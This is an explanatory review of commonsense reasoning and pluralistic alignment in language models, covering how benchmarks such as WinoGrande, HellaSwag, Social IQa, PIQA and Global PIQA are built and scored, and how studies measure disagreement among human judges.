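# Commonsense reasoning and pluralistic alignment in language models: what each means and how they are measured

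## What common sense and pluralistic alignment mean

Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from everyday knowledge about objects, events and people that speakers and writers leave unstated. Pluralistic alignment means making an AI model serve people with differing values and views, instead of fitting it to one average preference. Researchers have studied commonsense reasoning in AI for decades, while the term "pluralistic alignment" dates only from about 2024. Researchers measure both by comparing a model's answers with human judgments, so the results depend on who the judges were and how the researchers handled disagreements between them.

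### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. After "She left the ice cream in the sun and it", a good model puts most of the probability on "melted", a little on "dripped" and almost none on "sang". To write, the program picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to give higher probability to the text that came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that if internet users answer a question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, this training pushes the model toward the same split.

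Base models follow instructions poorly, so developers add post-training. They usually start with instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses. Next, raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces this method from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017, through text summaries in 2020, to general-purpose assistants in 2022. Variants include direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and constitutional AI, in which a model supplies the feedback, guided by principles that people have written.

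A standard reward model gives each response a single score. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply and 40 prefer a gentle one, the score will favor bluntness, and it will not show whether the 40 were careless or wanted something different. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) objects that standard methods maximize averaged preferences without explicitly accounting for variation among people.

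### Commonsense knowledge and commonsense reasoning

In a two-sentence story, Nadia puts the ice cream on the kitchen counter and goes out to see a film. When she comes home, she fetches a cloth.

Most adults know at once what the cloth is for, although the story mentions no puddle. They rely on facts the story leaves out: ice cream melts in a warm room, a film lasts long enough for that to happen, and people generally wipe up spills in their own kitchens. These facts are commonsense knowledge, and inferring the puddle from them is commonsense reasoning. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) describes common sense as intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, based on rich background knowledge of how the physical and social world works.

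Such conclusions are likely but never certain. If the kitchen is in an unheated mountain hut in January, the ice cream probably hasn't melted and Nadia wants the cloth for something else. Philosophers call such inferences defeasible, because new information can overturn them. Choi thinks this partly explains why earlier AI programs built on formal logic failed, since a system that draws only guaranteed conclusions will rarely conclude anything about Nadia's counter. She thinks scale was the bigger obstacle, because nobody could write enough rules by hand. She also notes that people go straight to the likely explanation without listing the alternatives, whereas most tests give the model a fixed set of options.

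Choi also observes that there is no sharp line between knowledge and reasoning, which complicates testing. One reader may remember what happens to melted ice cream because she has cleaned it up, while another works it out from what she knows about heat, and both give the same answer. A model trained on many similar stories may likewise give that answer from memory.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) names physical, social and temporal commonsense as categories, and understanding Nadia's story takes all three: melting is physical, the length of a film is temporal, and the habit of cleaning up after oneself is social. Other lists divide the subject differently. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) adds spatial, causal and counterfactual kinds, but its example of a causal fact, that rain makes roads slippery, could also be called physical. This looseness carries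 over to the tests. According to *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022), Social IQa, a well-known test of social situations, in fact covers a broad range of abilities that its makers did not clearly define.

Researchers also disagree about what "common sense" covers. As late as 2021, *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* listed "What exactly is common sense?" as its first research question. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the definitions in earlier work. Setting aside five foundational or theoretical papers, it found that none of the twenty others it cites gave even one defining feature. Those twenty described common sense in anything from a sentence to a paragraph, and nearly all relied on a 2004 description of ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. That description equates common sense with the millions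 of basic facts that most people possess.

That definition includes much that people learn from books. In 1995, Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project to write down common sense by hand, described common sense more narrowly as facts so obvious that no encyclopedia prints them and that telling them to someone might offend them, such as that you have to be awake to eat. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave the example that London is in the south of England, which can be checked in any atlas. Do and colleagues call this second kind of fact "referenced knowledge".

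Ernest Davis, who has surveyed the commonsense tests, thinks the boundary is too vague to be worth drawing precisely. Do and colleagues tried to draw it by having three annotators label test questions, then looking for the features that best separated the two kinds of knowledge. The two that stood out were whether a person can learn the fact from their own experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief. These criteria are sensible, but they make common sense depend on where and how a person has lived. Someone who grew up beside a lake that freezes knows from experience how thick ice must be to walk on, while someone from Singapore would have to look it up. Common sense also changes over time. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* gives the example of the Earth going round the Sun, which was once an uncommon idea.

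### What a test score can show

A test score is hard to interpret when what the test measures is loosely defined. Psychologists faced this problem with intelligence and depression, which can't be measured directly, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after, and criterion validity if its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability.

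Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain the difference with a depression questionnaire. The questionnaire has criterion validity if its scores match psychiatrists' diagnoses. But one that asks mostly about sleep and appetite and neglects low mood could pass that check and still be a poor measure of depression. In medical AI, they write, a set of exam questions has criterion validity if a model's score predicts its accuracy on real patients. A comparable check for common sense would test whether models that do well on a quiz about kitchens also make fewer mistakes when they plan a dinner.

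Test-makers often skip such checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, and only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues cite commonsense tests as a case where reasoning is hard to separate from what a model already knows. They propose testing the required facts separately first, then adjusting the score.

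More recent evidence suggests that a test's name is a weak guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two reasoning tests often ranked the models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, although they should have if reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities and the tests separated them. One test of social bias, scored by accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. There are at least two possible explanations: the tests may fail to isolate the abilities, or models that improve at one thing may tend to improve at everything. Either way, a high score on a commonsense test does not show what produced it.

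### From common sense to disagreement

Researchers around Yejin Choi at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI went from studying common sense to studying pluralistic alignment, and their path shows why the two subjects belong together. They began with everyday facts, building ATOMIC, a collection of more than 1.3 million commonsense rules and facts written in ordinary language, and COMET, a model that learned from it to make inferences about new situations. Given the statement that Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET infers that he wants to start a fire.

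The group then applied the same method to moral judgments. They trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgments about everyday situations, and Choi reports that it reached 80 to 92% accuracy, against 52.3% for GPT-3 without such training. People vetted the answers, so accuracy here means agreement with those people. Who they are hardly matters for Gary's matches, since almost anyone would say the same, but it matters more for whether one may kill a bear to please a child, one of the cases Delphi had to judge. Choi listed as an open question how to make the underlying collection of norms represent more cultures.

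In a 2025 interview (Stanford HAI, *Yejin Choi*, 2025), Yejin Choi said that work with the moral philosopher John Tasioulas on how machines make moral decisions had led her to pluralistic alignment. She described it as the idea that a question may have several answers, whereas current models are based on the assumption that there is a single "gold" answer, the testing term for the one answer counted as correct. Her doctoral student Taylor Sorensen, who also worked on Delphi and on a successor to COMET, credits the group with coining the term "pluralistic alignment". Before that, the group had built a dataset that attaches 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 everyday situations, so that opposing considerations appear side by side. Sorensen contrasts this with the usual practice in the field, where the makers of most datasets try to minimize disagreement among raters and treat what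 remains as noise.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Sorensen and colleagues describe three things a pluralistic model might do, and most later work uses their scheme.

They start by separating two sorts of answer. A *correct* answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or with which the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of significant parts of the population. Developers may impose further limits, for safety for instance. All the reasonable answers to a question $x$ together form its Overton window, $W(x)$, a term from political science for the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. The three forms are then:

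- **Overton pluralism**: one response presents all the reasonable views on a question. Formally, the model's output for $x$ is the whole of $W(x)$.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the model faithfully takes on a view, value or group's outlook when asked to. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, its response is consistent with $a$ or follows from it.
- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. For every answer $y$, the probability that the model gives $y$ matches the share of the population that gives it.

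If a town asked its adults whether the public library should fine people who return books late, 55% might say yes, 30% might want no fines, and 15% might want to fine only adults. An Overton-pluralistic model asked the same question describes all three positions in one answer. A steerable model, asked to answer as someone who puts poor families' access to books first, argues consistently from that priority, probably against fines. A distributionally pluralistic model gives a single short answer each time. If asked 1,000 times, it says yes about 550 times, no fines about 300 times, and adults only about 150 times.

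A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with the majority, but its distribution of answers is far from the town's. A common measure of this gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Here it is (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.45. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no fines" 40% of the time has a distance of only 0.15, but it never gives the view held by 15% of the town. The Overton answer includes every view but, unless it adds the figures, leaves the reader thinking that the town splits evenly.

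Sorensen and colleagues see problems with each form. For an Overton answer, somebody must decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless choice creates false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. For steering, somebody must decide which outlooks to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality invites stereotypes. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also needs a target population, and nobody has settled which one a general assistant with users everywhere should match. The forms also suit different uses. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey on a model needs the distribution, while a company running customer support would not want answers that vary at random.

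### Whose judgments define success

The library example assumed that the population was the adults of one town. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that every claim about pluralism must state its population explicitly. They review work available up to 14 October 2026 and ask of each study what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments define success. The three forms answer the first question. The second requires a reference population, the people whose judgments a model is compared with. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between a population taken as a whole, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion.

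Their two questions help distinguish pluralistic alignment from related subjects such as personalization, which fits a model to one user. If an assistant learns that Elena dislikes library fines and answers her accordingly, she may be satisfied, but that doesn't show whether the model can represent the 55% who disagree with her. Ziems and colleagues classify personalization as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model adopts a single user's outlook, while Wu and Bodhwani treat it as an adjacent subject. Separating the two seems better for measurement because they require different evidence. A developer can check personalization against one person's later choices, but needs a sample of a population to check a claim about that population.

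Matching a country's dominant norm is also related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it. Suppose the whole country splits the way the town does. A model that answers "fine them" to every user known to live there gives the majority's view and leaves out 45% of the people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that such a model can seem well informed about a culture while overlooking substantial disagreement within it.

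Averages can mislead at any level. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%, though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Smaller groups would expose the error, but estimates for them are less precise. If a survey of 1,000 townspeople includes 40 mothers under thirty, a figure of 55% among them has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way.

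Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics. Of these, 29 papers specified both a form of pluralism and a real human reference. Some papers tested more than one combination, which gives 38 entries in all:

| Form of pluralism | Population as a whole | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

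Research has concentrated on steering models and matching distributions, most often with countries as the reference. Only four entries concern Overton pluralism, and all four use a population as a whole as the reference. Under the review's criteria, no study has tested whether a single response covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, such as all the positions that parents of young children take on library fines. To fill that gap, Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group finds defensible. The empty cell for steering matters less, because a request to argue from a general value often names no population. They caution that the counts cover only what their search found, not the whole field.

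Commonsense tests also have a reference population, although their makers seldom call it that. Do and colleagues note that almost all commonsense datasets come from crowd workers, who are paid to write and label questions online. Most of the tests are multiple-choice. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* attributes this to early precedent, easy automatic scoring and the preferences of DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the work. Every multiple-choice question needs a gold answer, and using one assumes that people agree, much as averaging preferences does in post-training. Neither the gold answer nor the average records how many people disagreed or who they were.

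How much this matters depends on the question. Ice cream melts in a warm kitchen no matter who labels the statement. But *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* also lists as common sense that it is customary to bring a small gift when visiting someone's house. If a test marks this "true", its answer reflects the customs of the society its labellers came from. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, the melting is a correct answer and the gift may be only a reasonable one, depending on how many people across backgrounds would agree. They count an answer as correct if an overwhelming majority would agree with it. That is close to what most people mean by common sense, but surveys show that people disagree about a fair number of the beliefs called common sense. To decide whether a claim like the gift custom is correct or only reasonable, a test-maker therefore has to ask people, and the result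 may depend on who is asked.

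## Commonsense tests with one correct answer

The standard commonsense tests consist mostly of questions on which the people consulted agreed. Each question has a short text and two to five options, one of which is the gold answer, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. The tests differ mainly in where the wrong options come from, which matters because a model that can recognize a wrong option by its style can score well without the everyday knowledge being tested.

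### Pronoun puzzles

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the oldest of these formats in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader has to know how objects fit in containers. The wrong answer is the other object in the sentence, so test writers don't have to invent one. The pairing also keeps a model from scoring well by always picking the trophy, since that answer is wrong for one of the two sentences.

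Experts wrote the schemas by hand, fewer than 300 in all. People get about 92% of them right, according to a 2015 study by David Bender. In a 2016 contest on similar pronoun problems, the best program scored 58%.

WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019, scaled the idea up to about 44,000 questions and replaced the pronoun with a blank. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs, using words from how-to articles to vary the topics. Other workers then answered each question, and the researchers discarded questions that these workers got wrong or thought had two possible answers.

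### Wrong answers written by people

CommonsenseQA (Talmor and colleagues, 2019) is a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Each question began with a concept and three others that ConceptNet links to it in the same way. For "ice cream", these might be "freezer", "cone" and "birthday party", all places where one finds it. A crowd worker wrote a question that only one of the three answers correctly, such as where Nadia should keep ice cream that she wants to eat next week. The other two became wrong options. The worker picked a fourth option from ConceptNet and made up a fifth.

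For Social IQa, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers turn events from ATOMIC into some 38,000 questions about social situations, each with three options. Workers wrote some of the wrong options to be wrong. Others are correct answers to a different question about the same situation. Suppose Marek lends his neighbor a drill, and the question is how the neighbor will feel. The right answer is "grateful", and one wrong option is "wanted to be helpful", which would be right if the question were why Marek lent the drill. Because a worker wrote that option as a correct answer, its style doesn't reveal that it is wrong here.

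PIQA, by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues (2020), tests physical common sense. Workers browsed a website of do-it-yourself instructions for inspiration, then wrote a practical goal, a solution that works and one that doesn't. The two solutions often differ by only a few words. For example, two solutions for sucking up an egg yolk with a plastic bottle differ in whether you squeeze the bottle before or after holding it to the yolk.

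People who write wrong answers for a test tend to use recognizable patterns, such as words like "never" and "nothing" or shorter sentences. These patterns may vary, but a model trained on thousands of examples learns them. Researchers call them annotation artifacts, and one group stopped using human-written wrong answers because of them.

### Adversarial filtering

In adversarial filtering, a language model writes wrong answers and a second model removes the ones that are easy to spot. SWAG, released in 2018, was the first test to use this method. It shows a caption from a video and four candidates for the next caption, one of which is real. People scored 88%, while the best models scored under 60%. Within months, BERT, a new model from Google, scored over 86%.

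In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done it. When they removed the first caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the caption but shuffled the words inside each ending, it lost less than 10 points. With both changes, it scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT had evidently learned to detect differences in word choice between the machine-written endings and real captions.

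HellaSwag is the replacement that they built, with better models in both roles. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the opening of a real text and what actually came next. The texts are video captions and articles from WikiHow, an online how-to manual.
2. Have a language model, here OpenAI's original GPT, write many false endings for each opening.
3. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part. On the training part, train a classifier, here BERT, to tell real endings from false ones.
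4. Run the classifier on the test part. Wherever it spots a false ending easily, swap in another of the candidates.
5. Split everything afresh, train a new classifier and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
6. Show the result to people and replace any false ending that they find realistic.

How far filtering lowered BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the model that wrote the endings. With endings from SWAG's older generator, accuracy never fell below about 75% however long the filtering ran, while with GPT's it fell below 30%. The length of the endings also mattered. For WikiHow, filtering brought BERT down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, since a longer ending gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, which was long enough for people to see the nonsense and short enough that BERT usually missed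 it.

The last step raised how often people picked the real ending for a video caption from 60% to 94%. Crowd workers saw six endings, one of them real, and over several rounds the makers replaced the false endings that workers rated as realistic. The makers then kept the 25,000 caption questions with the highest agreement and the 45,000 best questions from WikiHow.

HellaSwag's published human score for the whole test, 95.6%, is the accuracy of a majority vote among five crowd workers. One person answering alone would probably do somewhat worse. HellaSwag therefore removes disagreement twice, first in choosing the questions and again in computing the human score. That is reasonable for a test of what nearly everyone knows, but the 95.6% is not the share of people who would agree with a given answer.

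BERT's larger version scored 47.3%, even after training on HellaSwag's own examples. It scored 45.0% on activities absent from its training data and 49.7% on familiar ones. The filtering made the questions hard for the models of 2019, but they may not stay hard for later models. Zellers and colleagues expected this and argued that benchmarks should be rebuilt as models improve.

WinoGrande and PIQA used a lighter variant, which trains many simple classifiers and removes whole questions that those classifiers usually answer correctly, without writing new answers.

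### Scoring by log-likelihood

A base model continues text and may never state a choice, so researchers infer one from its probabilities. They attach each option to the question in turn and look up how probable the model finds each token, or piece of text, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole option. In practice they add the logarithms:

$$\log P(\text{option} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

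The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and a total nearer to zero means a more likely option. Suppose option 1 has a total of −12 over 6 tokens and option 2 has −10 over 4. Based on totals, the model picks option 2, to which it assigns about seven times the probability ($e^{2} \approx 7.4$). But each extra token usually lowers the total, so comparing totals favors short options. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −2 for option 1 and −2.5 for option 2, so the model picks option 1. If option 1 is the gold answer, the same probabilities produce a wrong answer using totals and a right one using averages.

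The average is biased too, because it favors options that contain set phrases. After "the Statue of", for example, a model gives "Liberty" a probability close to 1, which raises the average. The average also depends on how each model splits up words, so some researchers divide by the number of characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) instead. If option 1 has 22 characters and option 2 has 21, dividing by characters gives scores of −0.55 and −0.48, so option 2 again scores higher.

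Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, divide by length throughout when they score WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA. For some of their other tasks, where the same few labels recur, they also correct for how common an answer is. They subtract the log-probability that the model gives the answer when "N/A" stands in place of the question:

$$\text{Score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{N/A})$$

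Suppose option 1 scores −12 after the question and −11 after "N/A", while option 2 scores −10 and −7. The question makes both options less likely, but it lowers option 1's score by only 1 and option 2's by 3, so the model picks option 1.

Papers sometimes use different scoring rules for the same test. For PIQA, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports accuracy adjusted for length, while *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) adjusts for length on HellaSwag but not on PIQA. A gap of a point or two between figures from different papers may come from how accuracy was calculated.

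Post-trained models can write out their answer, and a program then searches the response for a fixed phrase that names the chosen letter. Writing a response lets the model reason before it chooses, so its score and a base model's score on the same questions measure somewhat different things.

### Scores from release to 2026

Models matched human scores on some of these tests within a few years. In the table, Unicorn is a model that Choi's group trained on several commonsense datasets together, and KEAR is a Microsoft system that looks up related facts before answering. The GPT-4 scores come from OpenAI's launch report, and OpenAI gave the model a few solved examples before testing it.

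| Test | Guessing | People | Best model at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 94% | 79% | 87.5% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.3% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% | 89.4% (KEAR, 2021) |
| Social IQa | 33% | 84.4% | 64.5% | 83.2% (Unicorn, 2021) |
| PIQA | 50% | 95% | 77% | 90.1% (Unicorn, 2021) |

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. By these figures, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA were saturated by 2023 and Social IQa very nearly was, while the best scores on WinoGrande and PIQA were still 5 to 7 points below the ceiling. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so they have very likely closed most of that gap.

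On Social IQa, people missed the gold answer about one time in six, even though the questions are supposed to be obvious. Some of those misses are slips, and others presumably come from people reading the situation differently. Once a model reaches the human score of 84%, further gains may only mean that it has learned the labellers' preferences. Audits have also since found outright errors in several of these tests.

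Developers of leading models have switched to other measures. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3 Pro listed about 20 benchmarks, of which one, Global PIQA, tested common sense. A year later, its benchmark tables for Gemini 4 covered coding, office work, cybersecurity, science and similar tasks, and included no commonsense test.

Researchers still use the old tests to study small models and training methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), on training one model across several data centers, uses HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and WinoGrande. *General Decision Models* (2026) uses 200 questions each from CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Small models still score well below the maximum. In *Think Twice* (2026), a set of small open base models scored between about 76% and 82% on PIQA and between 61% and 71% on WinoGrande.

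Comparing training methods requires a test that can distinguish between two models of a given size. *Beyond Perplexity* compares methods using models with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. These models scored 27 to 28% on HellaSwag, barely above guessing, but 58 to 60% on PIQA. The margin of error on PIQA was over one point either way, so most of the differences between methods on that test could be due to chance.

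*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* dropped CommonsenseQA because its models defaulted to the most common answer regardless of how they were trained. It kept HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, where scores varied by at least two points and roughly tracked how well each model predicted unseen text. Used this way, the tests are an easy way to check how training is going.

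### Global PIQA

The tests described so far are all in English and mostly reflect the everyday life of the English speakers who wrote them. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the PIQA format to 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it by hand; they were volunteers who were offered co-authorship. Nearly all earlier multilingual tests were translated from English, so they still reflected the habits of English speakers. Global PIQA has two parts, so that researchers can separate what a model knows about a culture from how well it handles a language.

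The culture-specific part, which the organizers call "non-parallel", has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, with two options per question. Native speakers wrote the questions directly in their own language and were told that an average speaker should know the answer. One group spent a month adapting sentences from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. The organizers encouraged questions about local foods, customs, objects and folklore. They also preferred options of similar length, because differences in length can bias log-likelihood scoring.

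A few groups used language models to draft questions. The two that reported figures kept only 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts. In the final set, 4.1% of the questions began as model drafts.

About 60% of the final questions are labeled culture-specific. One of the lead researchers, a native English speaker, assigned most of these labels from English translations. A question qualified if it described a local tradition, contained a word that doesn't translate well or had an answer that probably varies by region. This standard is loose, because many of the labeled questions mention a local dish or festival but can be answered by a reader who has never heard of it.

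The parallel part has 103 four-option questions in 131 language varieties. The questions cover object properties, timing, counting and space. Two native English speakers wrote them to be as free of local culture as possible. Google's Gemini models translated them, and native speakers corrected every translation.

Even these questions did not all work in every language. The organizers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar after finding that at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east or west, so its version omits two questions. The Urhobo translator borrowed English words for blue and yellow because Urhobo has only three color terms.

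Fifteen people answered culture-specific questions in 12 varieties without seeing the gold answers. They averaged 95.1%, and nobody scored below 91%. This was not a full study of human accuracy, and it covered none of the varieties where models do worst. It is therefore hard to know whether low scores in those varieties come from the model's errors or from flawed questions.

The 2026 revision of the paper tested 146 models. Some closed commercial systems averaged over 90% on both parts. The best model with openly available weights, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% on the culture-specific part and 82.4% on the parallel part. On the parallel part, it scored 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for sub-Saharan African languages.

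The best system overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every parallel question correctly in English but only 32% in Ekpeye, a gap of 68 points. Other closed systems had gaps ranging from 66 points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 79 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 99% in Finnish and 20% in Ekpeye). With four options and 101 questions, random guessing scores between about 17% and 33% in 95% of attempts, so none of these systems did clearly better than chance in Ekpeye.

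These gaps reflect the model's grasp of the language more than its common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently knows the facts, since it answers the same questions correctly in English. Correctors changed about 25 characters per question on average in Gemini's translations, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo, three of the four languages with the lowest parallel scores. Gemini could barely write these languages, so it is unsurprising that it struggled to read them. Such cases are also few, as the best model scored 90% or more in 125 of the 131 varieties.

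The culture-specific part revealed weak spots in 12 varieties, twice as many as the parallel part. In Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, the best score fell from 92% on the parallel part to 72% on the culture-specific part, and in Plateau Malagasy from 95% to 76%. The real drops are larger, because guessing yields 25% on the parallel part, which has four options per question, and 50% on the culture-specific part, which has two. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the best Lingala scores correspond to knowing about 89% of the answers on the parallel part and 44% on the culture-specific part.

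The paper treats such drops as a sign of weak cultural knowledge, but warns that difficulty varies between the sets. That warning matters for Sundanese, where the best score was 70%. Only 6% of the Sundanese questions are culture-specific, so culture can't account for most of the wrong answers.

Google's December 2025 page gives older scores of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90.9% for GPT-5.1 and 90.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The organizers have since rebuilt the dataset without some of its original contributors, so these scores aren't exactly comparable with the later ones. An average above 90% is close to what the fifteen human volunteers scored. For leading systems, the scores for individual languages are now more informative than the average.

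### Scoring a model against many answers

Global PIQA varies who writes the questions but still has one gold answer for each. Some everyday questions have several good answers, and people give some of them more often than others. Michael Boratko, Xiang Li and colleagues built ProtoQA (2020) around such questions. They took its training questions from *Family Feud*, a television game show where contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. For each evaluation question, they collected answers from 100 crowd workers. The model gives a ranked list of answers, and the scoring allows for several correct answers that differ in likelihood (Li, *Every Opinion Matters*, 2025).

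Suppose 100 workers are asked what people use to wipe up melted ice cream, and 60 say a cloth, 30 a paper towel and 10 a sponge. If models are allowed two answers, one that gives the cloth and the paper towel earns 90 points, the maximum. One that gives the cloth and the sponge earns 70, or 78% of the maximum. Both models would get full marks on a multiple-choice test with "cloth" as the gold answer.

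A ranked list doesn't show how much more common one answer is than the next. Li and colleagues later proposed a measure that compares the two sets of frequencies directly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the share of the time the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. A model that says "cloth" 50% of the time, "paper towel" 35% and "sponge" 15% has a divergence of about 0.02 from the workers. A model that gives those answers 90%, 8% and 2% of the time has a divergence of about 0.31, although it ranks them in the right order.

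Li reports a correlation of 0.73 between the automatic method's scores and people's own scoring of the answers. GPT-4, given a few examples, had a divergence of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for people. GPT-4 had matched people on HellaSwag, so matching one gold answer evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

The method has three weaknesses. Someone has to decide which free-text answers mean the same thing, such as "rag" and "cloth", and the score depends on those decisions. The formula also gives an infinite penalty if even one person gave an answer that the model never produces, so researchers have to set aside a little probability for unseen answers. Finally, 100 workers give only rough frequencies, so a true share of 10% could easily show up as 5% or 15%.

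This kind of scoring applies distributional pluralism to everyday facts, with the crowd workers as the reference population. A different hundred people might name a mop or newspaper instead. Li acknowledges that the answers may be biased toward certain populations and is working to extend the data to more of the world.

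## Audits of the commonsense tests

ProtoQA accepts several answers to a question, but most commonsense tests accept only one. Several groups have checked whether people would choose that answer, and whether a model can find it without understanding the question. A 2026 study also tested whether a good score predicts good performance on other tasks.

### Whether people agree with the gold answer

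In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had people rate how plausible each answer option is by itself, instead of choosing the best one. They took 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA and showed people a question with one of its options, to rate from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each of the 1,000 options, and nobody saw two options for the same question. If the gold answers are sound, they should get the highest average ratings.

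On 22.4% of the questions in each test, raters gave the highest rating to an option other than the gold answer. One Social IQa question asks how Ash will feel after failing a test, retaking it and making up for the failure. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the gold answer. Many people in Ash's position would feel all three. Palta and colleagues read the 56 mismatched questions and found that the most common faults were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the wording of the question. They also read a sample of 56 questions where the ratings and the gold answer agreed, and found no prominent fault in most of them.

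Still, 22.4% overstates how many gold answers are wrong. Judging from the published averages, the gold answer trailed the top-rated option by only about half a point on mismatched questions. With five raters, two or three people moving one step on the scale can make that difference. Palta and colleagues also had people choose from the full list of options, as in the tests, and the majority's choice matched the gold answer more than 87% of the time overall and about 70% of the time on the mismatched questions. Both the ratings and the majority's choice went against the gold answer on only about 7% of questions.

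The remaining disagreement limits what a very high score can mean. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 89% on the Social IQa sample and 87% on the CommonsenseQA sample, roughly what the best systems scored in 2021. To score 95%, a model would have to match the original label on some questions where most people chose a different answer.

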